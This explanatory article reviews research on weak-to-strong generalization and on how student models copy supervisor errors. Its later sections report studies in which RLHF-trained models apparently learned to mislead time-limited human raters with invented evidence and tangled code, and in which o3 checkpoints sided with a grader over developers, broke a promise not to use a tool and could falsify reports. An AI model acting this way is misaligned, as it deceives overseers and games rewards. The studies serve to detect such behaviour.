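A developer can compare the student's scores with the supervisor's without knowing any correct answers. Let q be the difference between them, the supervisor's score minus the student's. The gain can then be written as

gain = ‖q‖² − 2⟨f, q⟩

where ⟨f, q⟩ is the average over all cases of the correct score multiplied by q. Unlabelled data are enough to work out ‖q‖², but ⟨f, q⟩ depends on the correct scores.

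Li and Cai show the consequence with two imaginary worlds that have the same cases, supervisor and student. The supervisor's score is 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it answers 2u + z. In the first world the correct score is u/2 + v. The supervisor is right about v, so dropping it raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25. In the second world every correct score has the opposite sign, so the supervisor is wrong about v and dropping it cuts the squared error from 11.25 to 8.25.

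Everything a developer could observe without correct answers is the same in both worlds. Any method that uses only unlabelled data must therefore be wrong at least half the time, in one of the two worlds, about whether the student improved, no matter how much data it has.

A few cases with reference labels can supply the missing information, because averaging label times q over them estimates ⟨f, q⟩. In this example a single accurate label is enough, since the product is always positive in the first world and always negative in the second. Real labels are noisier, and the gain may be close to zero. Halving the gain's magnitude roughly quadruples the number of labels required.

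Li and Cai also simulated the harder task of judging many possible gains at once, and measured how many labels were needed for a 90% chance of getting them all right. When all the gains depended on the same missing information, about 100 to 110 labels were enough, whether there were 2 gains or 256. When each gain depended on different information, the number rose from 175 labels for 2 gains to 749 for 256. Randomly chosen labels may also miss rare kinds of cases. A kind that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 labels.

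### When disagreement measures improvement

If the target is within the student's reach, ⟨f, q⟩ is zero and the gain equals ‖q‖². The developer can then calculate the improvement without any clean labels, simply by measuring how far the student departs from its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this quantity the misfit and prove a more general result:

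student's squared error ≤ supervisor's squared error − misfit

The result requires the student's set of possible functions to be convex, meaning that a blend of any two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds, for example, when training changes only the last layer of a neural network. The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The supervisor, the student and the target form a triangle. The student is the closest point to the supervisor in a convex set that contains the target, so the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from supervisor to target is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances. For the linear student above, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the misfits of 1 and 4 equal the gains.

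If the student can't quite represent the target or the data are limited, the inequality still holds with extra error terms, which shrink as the student's features improve and the data grow. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other losses, including the cross-entropy used for classification. It also relaxes the convexity requirement by considering blends of several student models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

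In these results, disagreement with the supervisor is a good sign only if the student can represent the target exactly or almost exactly. In the first of Li and Cai's two worlds, the student disagrees with its supervisor only where the supervisor has useful information.

### Imitable errors and random noise

Burns and colleagues tested how the type of error matters by building artificial supervisors for a set of science questions. They recorded a medium-sized GPT-4-family model's internal representation of each question, which is a long list of numerical features. Each supervisor was a linear classifier trained on 10,000 questions using only the first part of the list. It then labelled 13,000 other questions for students that used more of the list. Each student had all of its supervisor's features, so it could in principle reproduce all of the supervisor's answers.

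For comparison, the researchers also flipped some of the correct labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as the supervisors' labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features.

| Source of the errors | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| A classifier with fewer features | Little or no improvement on the supervisor |
| Random flips of correct labels | Accuracy well above that of the labels |
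| A 300-feature classifier plus random flips | Accuracy close to that of the 300-feature classifier |

In the first version, the students agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, a sign that they were learning the mistakes. Agreement was below 100%, probably because the training data were limited and the training method mildly penalised large weights.

A student can overcome random label errors more easily than systematic ones. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, about 70% of the labels on any kind of question are still right, so the correct answer remains the best prediction. When a supervisor gets every question of one kind wrong, the student has no correct labels of that kind to learn from.

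In the mixed version, which is the most relevant to average accuracy, the student was more accurate than its noisy labels, but its accuracy levelled off near that of the underlying classifier. We would expect this if the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as Student A did with the film reviews. These students used logistic regression, a standard method for yes/no answers, so Li and Cai's formulas do not apply exactly, but the results follow the pattern the formulas predict.

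Burns and colleagues also created artificial labels for several of their other language tasks. Every set had the same error rate as a real weak model, but the errors fell in different places: on random questions, on the longest or shortest ones, on those where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those it answered correctly with the most confidence. The students' PGR still varied widely across the sets. When all the errors were on the longest questions, students learned those errors much faster than they learned a weak model's natural mistakes. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

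### Mistakes that clash with correct labels

In the linear account, a student fails to copy a mistake when it lacks the necessary features. A large language model has so many features that it may rarely lack the ones it needs. Lang and colleagues offer another explanation, based on their keyword rule for film reviews. Copying a mistake may force the student to get similar cases wrong too.

Suppose the rule labels an enthusiastic review as unfavourable because it contains the word "horrible". A paraphrase that uses "incredible" instead gets the correct label. A student that gives both versions the same answer cannot match both labels. If most similar reviews are labelled correctly, such a student matches more labels by answering correctly.

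Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the student's error within each class. Let α be the supervisor's error rate in the class and d the rate at which student and supervisor disagree. A third quantity, c, measures how closely the correctly and incorrectly labelled reviews are connected. In any large enough group of correctly labelled reviews, if the group contains a share x of all the correctly labelled reviews, then its paraphrases must include at least a share cx of the incorrectly labelled ones. For a student that gives every paraphrase of a review the same answer,

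student's error rate ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c)

(The full theorem adds a term for reviews where the student's answer changes with the wording, and applies only if the student fits the supervisor's labels reasonably well.) If there is no connection, c is 0 and the bound is d + α, which holds for any student. A larger c lowers the bound, possibly below the supervisor's own error rate.

Using paraphrases generated by language models, the researchers estimated c at about 0.85 for unfavourable reviews and 0.50 for favourable ones. A tighter version of the bound then capped the student's error at 5% on unfavourable reviews, compared with 11% for the rule, and at 37% on favourable ones, compared with 33% for the rule. It therefore correctly predicted a net improvement only for unfavourable reviews. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one small experiment and an approximate search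 for the worst-connected groups.

A student trained on the same labels can also copy the rule perfectly. Lang and colleagues describe a student that sees only how often each word appears. It can reproduce all of the rule's labels, including the wrong ones, by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative one and every other word zero. The student that did better used features from SentenceBERT, a language model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, and could not fit the rule's labels exactly.

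### Students that can fit everything

In all of these explanations, something prevents the student from matching its supervisor. Without that obstacle, a student trained on enough labels should imitate its supervisor. If the linear student in the two-dimensional example also had the feature v, the added capacity would let it reproduce either supervisor's scores exactly, and its squared error would rise from 4 or 1 to 5.

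Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, object to the theories of misfit and label correction because a student that cannot fit its supervisor might just have different abilities rather than be stronger. They instead studied two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, and gave the student many more units than its supervisor so that it could fit everything the supervisor produced. Such a student can still outperform its supervisor, but only if training stops early. With continued training, it mimics the supervisor and has the same error.

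Early stopping helps because the student learns some patterns faster than others. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a version in which each pattern has its own learning speed, ψ. After training for time t, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of the supervisor's score on that pattern.

To see the effect, take the second supervisor from the example, with scores of 4u + 2v and a target of 3u. Give the student both features, with a speed of 1 for u and 0.01 for v. At time 5 it has learned 99% of the supervisor's u part but only 5% of its v part, and its squared error is about 0.96. By time 100 the error is 2.6, and by time 1,000 it is 5, the same as the supervisor's. (The error is almost zero for a moment near time 1.4, when the student has learned three-quarters of 4u. Li and Cai point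 out that a supervisor's error can cancel a learner's own shortfall in this way.)

Stopping at time 5 removes the mistake in v because the student learns it slowly, but leaves the mistake in u almost untouched. Early stopping does not remove a mistake that the student learns as quickly as the target.

The supervisor's error also limits how much the student can gain. If errors are scaled so that always answering zero has an error of 1, the student's error cannot fall much below the square of the supervisor's. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error near 0.01, but if the supervisor's error is 0.8, the student's could fall only to about 0.64. Medvedev and colleagues proved this limit for supervisors trained as well as their size allows. Oliveira and Paquette show that students can reach it on simple targets, under an assumption that their simulations support.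 When the target combines simple and complex patterns, training may need to stop at different times for different parts, and the gain can be smaller.

### Why larger GPT-4 students copied less

On this account, a student that can represent more should be able to copy more of its supervisor's mistakes. But in the GPT-4 experiments, larger students repeated fewer of them. Both can be true if size is a poor measure of how easily a student can represent a particular supervisor's errors. In the linear model, adding features makes S larger and changes nothing else. A larger language model also has different features, which may make a small model's mistakes harder to represent or slower to learn.

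Burns and colleagues make the related conjecture that if two students are equally good at the task, the one better at imitating the labels will learn less desirable behaviour from ordinary training. The late fall in accuracy during training and the poor results when the question contained the supervisor's answer both fit this conjecture. But Burns and colleagues did not measure how easily their largest students could represent the supervisors' natural errors, so the explanation remains untested.

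Li and Cai's exact formulas also assume a setting quite different from these experiments, with squared loss and a linear learner whose features are fixed. Li and Cai tested the formulas only on synthetic data. Burns and colleagues mostly retrained whole networks, which changes the features as well as the weights. The formulas don't give correction rates either. If the sign of each score in the two-dimensional example were read as a yes/no answer, both supervisors and both students would be right every time, although their squared errors range from 1 to 5.

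Nonlinear students may also recover information that the supervisor left out. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a model in which the student learns easy features from its supervisor and uses its own broader pretraining to learn harder ones that the supervisor cannot capture. The linear student in the earlier example learned from its supervisor to ignore z completely. A pretrained language model whose supervisor ignores sarcasm might learn to ignore it too, or might still recognise it, depending on what the model learned in pretraining and how consistently the supervisor's labels contradict that knowledge.

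## Errors copied from the supervisor and errors the student would make anyway

A low correction rate is weak evidence that a student copied its supervisor's mistakes, because supervisors tend to make mistakes on hard cases, and other models would get many of those wrong too. To tell copied errors from errors the student would make anyway, a tester needs to know how a similar model performs without the supervisor's labels.

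### Splitting the test cases four ways

Goel and colleagues made this comparison for 12 pairs of openly available language models on 15 language tasks, each with two possible answers. The supervisors had roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. As in the GPT-4 experiments, each supervisor learned from true labels on half the data and labelled the other half. All the students learned with the confidence loss. The researchers also trained another copy of the student's base model on the true labels the supervisor had used. They then sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether this copy was right, and measured the student's accuracy in each group.

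| Supervisor | Truth-trained model | Student's accuracy | Approximate share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97% | 76% |
| Wrong | Right | 71.9% | 10% |
| Right | Wrong | 42.2% | 3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12% | 11% |

(The shares follow from the average accuracies in the paper: 79.2% for the supervisor, 86.3% for the truth-trained model, and 89.2% of questions on which at least one of them was right.)

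When the supervisor was wrong but the same base model trained on true labels was right, the student repeated the supervisor's mistake 28.1% of the time. The student may have copied these mistakes, since the base model could avoid them after learning from true labels. The student's correct answers in this group must come from its own knowledge, because the supervisor's answers were wrong.

When both other models were wrong, the student was nearly always wrong too, so these errors are shared. The student answered 12% of these questions correctly, but that may be luck, since training a model on the other half of the data changed about 10% of its answers even when all the labels were true.

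When only the truth-trained model was wrong, the student can't have copied a mistake, because the supervisor was right. The student's accuracy in these cases was 42.2%, well above what chance changes would produce, so it had learned something from the supervisor that the truth-trained model had not learned from true labels alone. When the supervisor and the truth-trained model were both right, the student made few mistakes, and those were new.

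Together, these figures show how misleading a correction rate can be. In 1,000 questions, the supervisor makes about 208 mistakes and the student corrects about 85 of them, a correction rate of only 41%. But of the 123 or so mistakes that it repeats, the truth-trained model also makes about 95. That leaves 28 that the student may have copied. (These are rough estimates from averages over many tasks. The four groups imply an overall accuracy of about 84% for the student, and the measured figure was 82.5%.)

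Even 28 may be too high a figure for copied errors, since a second model trained on the true labels would also miss some questions that the first got right. But the confidence loss discourages imitating the supervisor, so ordinary training might have produced more copying.

The student also reproduced some wrong labels without carrying the mistake over to new questions. When only the supervisor was wrong, the student gave the supervisor's wrong answer 44% of the time on its own training questions and 28% of the time on the test questions.

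### A test for copying

The same comparison works for other students. It measures how often three models give the supervisor's wrong answer on the supervisor-error set: the student, the truth-trained model, and the base model before any training on the supervisor's labels.

In the invented film-review example, the supervisor mislabels 300 of 1,000 reviews and Student A repeats 120 of those mistakes. Suppose the comparison models, also invented, repeat the following numbers:

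| | 200 scattered mistakes | 100 sarcastic reviews | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Base model | 50 | 55 | 105 |
| Truth-trained model | 18 | 22 | 40 |

Student A repeats 40% of the supervisor's mistakes, while the truth-trained model repeats 13%. The difference is 80 reviews, 78 of which are sarcastic. On the scattered mistakes, Student A does almost as well as the truth-trained model.

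The base model read 45 of the sarcastic reviews correctly and Student A read none correctly, so training on the supervisor's labels introduced those 45 mistakes. The base model already misread the other 55. Training on true labels would have fixed at least 33 of these, but training on the supervisor's labels fixed none. The totals for the base model and Student A, 105 and 120, are too close to show either effect.

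A tester who knows only the strong ceiling can set a lower limit on how many of the student's repeated mistakes the truth-trained model doesn't share. With a ceiling of 95%, the truth-trained model makes 50 mistakes on the test, so it shares at most 50 of Student A's 120 repeated mistakes, and at least 70 must have another explanation. But this limit is often useless. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, the truth-trained model made about 137 mistakes per thousand questions, more than the number of supervisor mistakes the student repeated.

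Training runs differ by chance, so it is safer to train several models on the true labels and average their results. When there are more than two possible answers, a student's error should count as a repeat only if it is the same wrong answer the supervisor gave.

### Correcting overlap for chance

Researchers who compare models often summarise the overlap in their mistakes as a single number. One such measure, error consistency, takes the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong and corrects it using the chance baseline from the film-review example:

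error consistency = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

Student A and its supervisor have an observed share of 81% and an expected share of 64.8%, so their error consistency is 0.162/0.352, or 0.46. The truth-trained model and the supervisor are both right on 690 reviews and both wrong on 40, for an observed share of 73%. Their expected share is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 68%, so their error consistency is 0.16.

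The rise from 0.16 to 0.46 is better evidence of copying than a value above zero. The truth-trained model was not trained on the supervisor's labels, but it still makes some of the same mistakes because some reviews are hard for both.

Goel and colleagues extended error consistency to create Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the models' probabilities rather than just their top answers. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, error consistency counts a disagreement, while CAPA gives them an agreement of 0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.51, or about 50%. CAPA then corrects for chance with the same formula as error consistency, assuming that independent models would spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree as much as independent models with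 the same accuracies would. Positive values mean they agree more, and negative values mean they agree less. On tasks with two answers, CAPA and error consistency give similar results.

The researchers used CAPA to measure how similar each supervisor and student were before the student was trained on the supervisor's labels. The less similar the two models were, the more the student's accuracy improved. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the models. A plausible reason is that a supervisor with the same weaknesses as its student can correct few of the student's errors.

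Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't establish cause and effect. Similarity varied mostly by task and little between pairs of models, so some other feature of the tasks could explain part of the correlation. They also excluded three weaker supervisors after finding that training on their labels sometimes made students less accurate, so the correlation covers only reasonably good supervisors.

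### Experiments with a control

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider use classifiers called jet taggers to identify sprays of particles produced by top quarks. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained five small taggers, the students, using six supervisors, most of them much larger. The students learned from both the true labels and the supervisor's predicted probabilities. For comparison, they also trained the same five students on true labels alone.

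In all 30 combinations, the student repeated more of its supervisor's mistakes than its counterpart trained on true labels alone. One supervisor, ParT, wrongly accepted about 500 background jets, which are jets that did not come from top quarks. A student called Transformer accepted 329 of these after training on true labels alone and 372 after training with ParT. On the background jets that ParT had correctly rejected, training with ParT reduced the student's mistakes from 185 to 87.

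The student therefore became more accurate overall while repeating 43 more of ParT's mistakes. If it had only become a better tagger, both its total mistakes and the mistakes it shared with ParT should have fallen. But the student would have made most of the repeated mistakes anyway, since it made 329 of them without ParT's help. It could also have copied more than 43 mistakes if training with ParT corrected others in the same group.

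Agarwal and colleagues added a second control using jets on which two supervisors disagreed. When only one supervisor accepted a background jet, the student that had learned from that supervisor was more likely to accept it than the student that had learned from the other. The jet's difficulty can't easily explain this, because it is the same for both students.

Overall agreement can miss this kind of copying. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) cites earlier research in which students agreed with their supervisors only about as often as independently trained models did. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) separated the cases the supervisor got right from those it got wrong. For each group, they subtracted a control model's agreement with the supervisor from the student's.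 Some controls learned from the true labels in a different order. Others were trained like the students, but with equal probabilities for every class in place of the supervisor's answers.

Across more than 4,000 trained models, the supervisor's influence was often small and varied between datasets. Where it was substantial, it tended to raise agreement more on the supervisor's wrong answers than on its right ones. This may be partly because agreement on the wrong answers had more room to rise. If a control already agrees with 95% of the supervisor's right answers, the student's agreement on them can be at most five points higher.

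*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of shared errors by using a mistake that students almost never made on their own. It trained supervisors to end a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs. Before learning from them, the students did this in at most one of 808 samples, so almost any increase had to come from copying.

The students then wrote their own lists while the supervisor gave feedback on every step. One training method, forward KL, pushed the students towards the choices the supervisor would have made and raised their error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. Another, reverse KL, gave more weight to choices the students already tended to make and raised the error rate by less than 0.05 points. With this method, a student that almost never ends a list early gets very little feedback about doing so.

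Reverse-KL training did pass on the mistake when students already made it occasionally. One student ended 1.3% of its lists early before training and did so about as often as the supervisor afterwards. A student can make a mistake occasionally on its own and still learn from the supervisor to make it more often, so checking whether the control model ever makes it isn't enough. Some students also picked up the mistake when reverse-KL training continued for five times as long. In one family of models, the problem appeared when Li and colleagues sampled several outputs from the student, but not when they tested only its most likely output.

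### Similar mistakes in more capable models

A control trained on correct labels matters more if capable models make the same mistakes anyway. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and, within each band, used CAPA to measure how similar the mistakes were between models from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

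*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in larger collections. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company.

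This is consistent with the GPT-4 experiments, in which larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. The size gap between student and supervisor grew in those experiments, while Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy.

Some of the similarity in errors comes from the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was particularly tempting. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for tempting options by using other models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question would match by chance. If two wrong answers from those models match 80% of the time, a match between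 the pair being compared is unremarkable. After this correction, models whose responses to unrelated prompts had a more similar structure still tended to share more wrong answers, although the correlation was modest.

Mistakes in the reference labels can also make models look alike, because models that answer correctly will appear to make the same error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined this by having 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the average error by only about 5%, so bad reference answers were not the main cause.

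The results are less consistent for particular pairs of models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared scores on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, although most other models were strongly correlated. A control that works on one task may therefore be a poor guide to shared errors on another.

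Even a real difference in correlation may have little effect on the number of shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

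Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims, and if it is 0.26, both accept 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces the share more, to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small effect in 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers to read the models' judgements from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

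## Language-model tests confined to cases where the grader is wrong

A student that knows the answer and a student that imitates its supervisor give different answers only when the supervisor is wrong, so several groups have designed experiments around those cases. A model's correction rate is its accuracy on them.

Researchers have created such cases by training mistakes into a model, giving human raters little time to check answers, or teaching a model false facts about what its grader rewards.

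### A model that answers wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors on cue. The training label was correct if the prompt named Alice and came from a faulty rule if it named Bob. For addition, the rule accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so Bob's label for "23 + 45 = 78" was "true" and his label for "23 + 45 = 68" was "false". For customer reviews, the rule labeled a review positive if it contained any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. The researchers trained eight base models on each of 12 such datasets, producing 96 quirky models. The same model can answer correctly when the prompt names Alice, so its errors for Bob are mostly copied from his labels rather than mistakes it would make anyway.

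The researchers wanted to know whether the correct answer was still present inside the model when it gave Bob's wrong one. They looked for it using probes, the simple classifiers that Burns and colleagues had used on their students. Each probe multiplies the activations from one layer of the network by a set of weights and adds the results to score how likely a statement is to be true. The most successful type uses activations from two runs of each question, one with each possible answer attached.

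A developer who cannot check the answers to hard questions can often still check the answers to easy ones. To imitate this situation, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's questions, where the model's answers are trustworthy, and tested them on Bob's. In the most demanding test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Addition questions, for example, counted as harder when the numbers were larger.

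The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a true statement above a false one. Guessing gives 0.5. EleutherAI used the same measure in its replication. When the researchers moved probes from Alice to Bob without changing the difficulty, they scored them only on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. Bob's rule mislabels every statement in this set, so a probe that tracks the truth perfectly scores 1 and one that tracks Bob's answers perfectly scores 0. On the full set of questions, their scores would be closer because Bob's rule is sometimes right.

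Mallen and colleagues also adapted PGR to probes, using AUROC in place of accuracy. The floor, which replaces the supervisor's accuracy, is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on true labels in Alice's prompts. The best type of probe closed 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling when it was transferred from Alice's prompts to Bob's, and 75% when it also had to transfer from easy questions to hard ones. In the second test, which included questions that Bob's rule answers correctly, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

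Results differed widely between tasks. In the harder test, the same type of probe recovered 92% of the gap on customer reviews but only 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. On two datasets, about capital cities and the authors of books, the models had barely learned Bob's errors, so the floor and the ceiling were almost equal and PGR was meaningless.

The choice of layer also mattered. Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while some on later layers tracked whatever the model was about to output. On Alice's questions, the truth and the output are nearly always the same, so a high score there could come from either kind of probe. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing.

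They also tried to flag untrustworthy answers without working out the correct ones. They recorded the probes' scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual each new question's scores were compared with those. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector was nearly perfect on most datasets but weaker, at roughly 0.7 to 0.9, on the three where the model behaved similarly for Alice and Bob. This suggests that it wasn't responding only to the name "Bob", since it should then have worked equally well on every dataset. The scores on those three are still well above 0.5, though, so the name may have had some effect.

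### Raters with three minutes to decide

The errors in the quirky models follow rules that researchers wrote. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) instead studies the effects of weaknesses in human judgement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that a reward model predicts people will like. If people tend to approve certain kinds of wrong answer, the model can get more reward by producing them.

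In the reading task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to judge each answer. The researchers trained the model with two rewards, one from a reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other from a reward model trained on general comparisons of chatbot replies.

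In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. Raters in a pilot study mostly wrote two or three simple tests per program, so training rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. The reference labels were stricter and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average. In the reading task, the reference labels came from readers without a time limit.

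Wen and colleagues measured how often raters approved wrong answers, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Otherwise, the rate could have changed simply because the model was failing on different questions.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Change in true accuracy (points) | Little or none | −1.8 | Little or none |
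| Raters' error rate, all answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the general reward, the changes that Wen and colleagues report are enough to work out where the extra approval went. Approved answers are either right or wrong, and raters make errors by approving wrong answers or rejecting right ones. The change in wrongly approved answers, as a share of all answers, is therefore

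(change in approval − change in accuracy + change in rater error) / 2 = (9.4 + 1.8 + 7.4) / 2 = 9.3 points

Approval rose by 9.4 points, but the share of answers that were both right and approved rose by only 0.1 points, so almost all of the increase came from wrong answers.

Carelessness doesn't explain the raters' extra mistakes. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for being correct. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose much less than under the original rewards.

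The raters' comments suggest how the trained models misled them. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes supported one answer and then the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model's code became more tangled after RLHF but still passed the raters' simple tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3%, and its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

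### Problems with the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reading model had usually lacked the information it needed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. When the critics had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that 86–88% lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. When the critics reran the original training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

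Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward experiment but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer Llama model that could handle long texts and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

As a check, they cut the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text was the main reason the model had learned so little. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original drop must also have depended on the older model or how it answered.

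The original researchers defend their design in a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They point out that popular training software often shortens texts, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long article. The second point is partly convincing, since few people could read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. But the study's own raters could at least look up a quotation, which the reward model could not.

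Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, the other reading experiment, or the programming experiment, in which the code had shortened about a third of the problem descriptions. The raters' error rates are therefore still valid for the models they judged. But they are much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a model that cannot see the relevant text has little to gain from trying to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can encourage models to mislead people, but think the original study probably exaggerates the effect.

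### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When an automated grader scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning, developers can be unsure whether the model has learned to do what the grader rewards or what they intend. The model behaves identically in either case as long as the two agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these cases by teaching models that what the grader rewards differs from what the developers intend.

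The method has three steps:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might reward double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed.
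3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses double quotation marks.

The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show an AI model following those preferences, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The other party in the documents was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European Union law.

In early trials, Højmark and colleagues taught models about only one party's preference, but the models tended to assume that other parties wanted the same thing. A model might then have followed the grader's preference because it expected users to share it. When the preferences were stated in the prompt, models sometimes recognised the test, and one reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that choice.

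The researchers first checked the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had each trained to please a particular party. The method correctly identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions. The user-pleasing version appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four sets of tasks, possibly because the original model already favoured the grader and the extra training had not fully overcome this.

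They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader on questions of coding style. The trend was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The results changed much less over training when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leadership.

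Højmark and colleagues also tested a disagreement about honesty. The model had to promise not to use a certain editing tool, and was then given a coding task that it could complete only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| What the documents described | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
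| Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference (points) | 16 | 78 |

The late version had broken the promise at about the same 87% rate before it learned from any of these documents. Most of the difference therefore came from the second set of documents, which made the model far more likely to keep its word even though they described a leadership that wanted the task finished. The late version also showed a much larger difference than the early one in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

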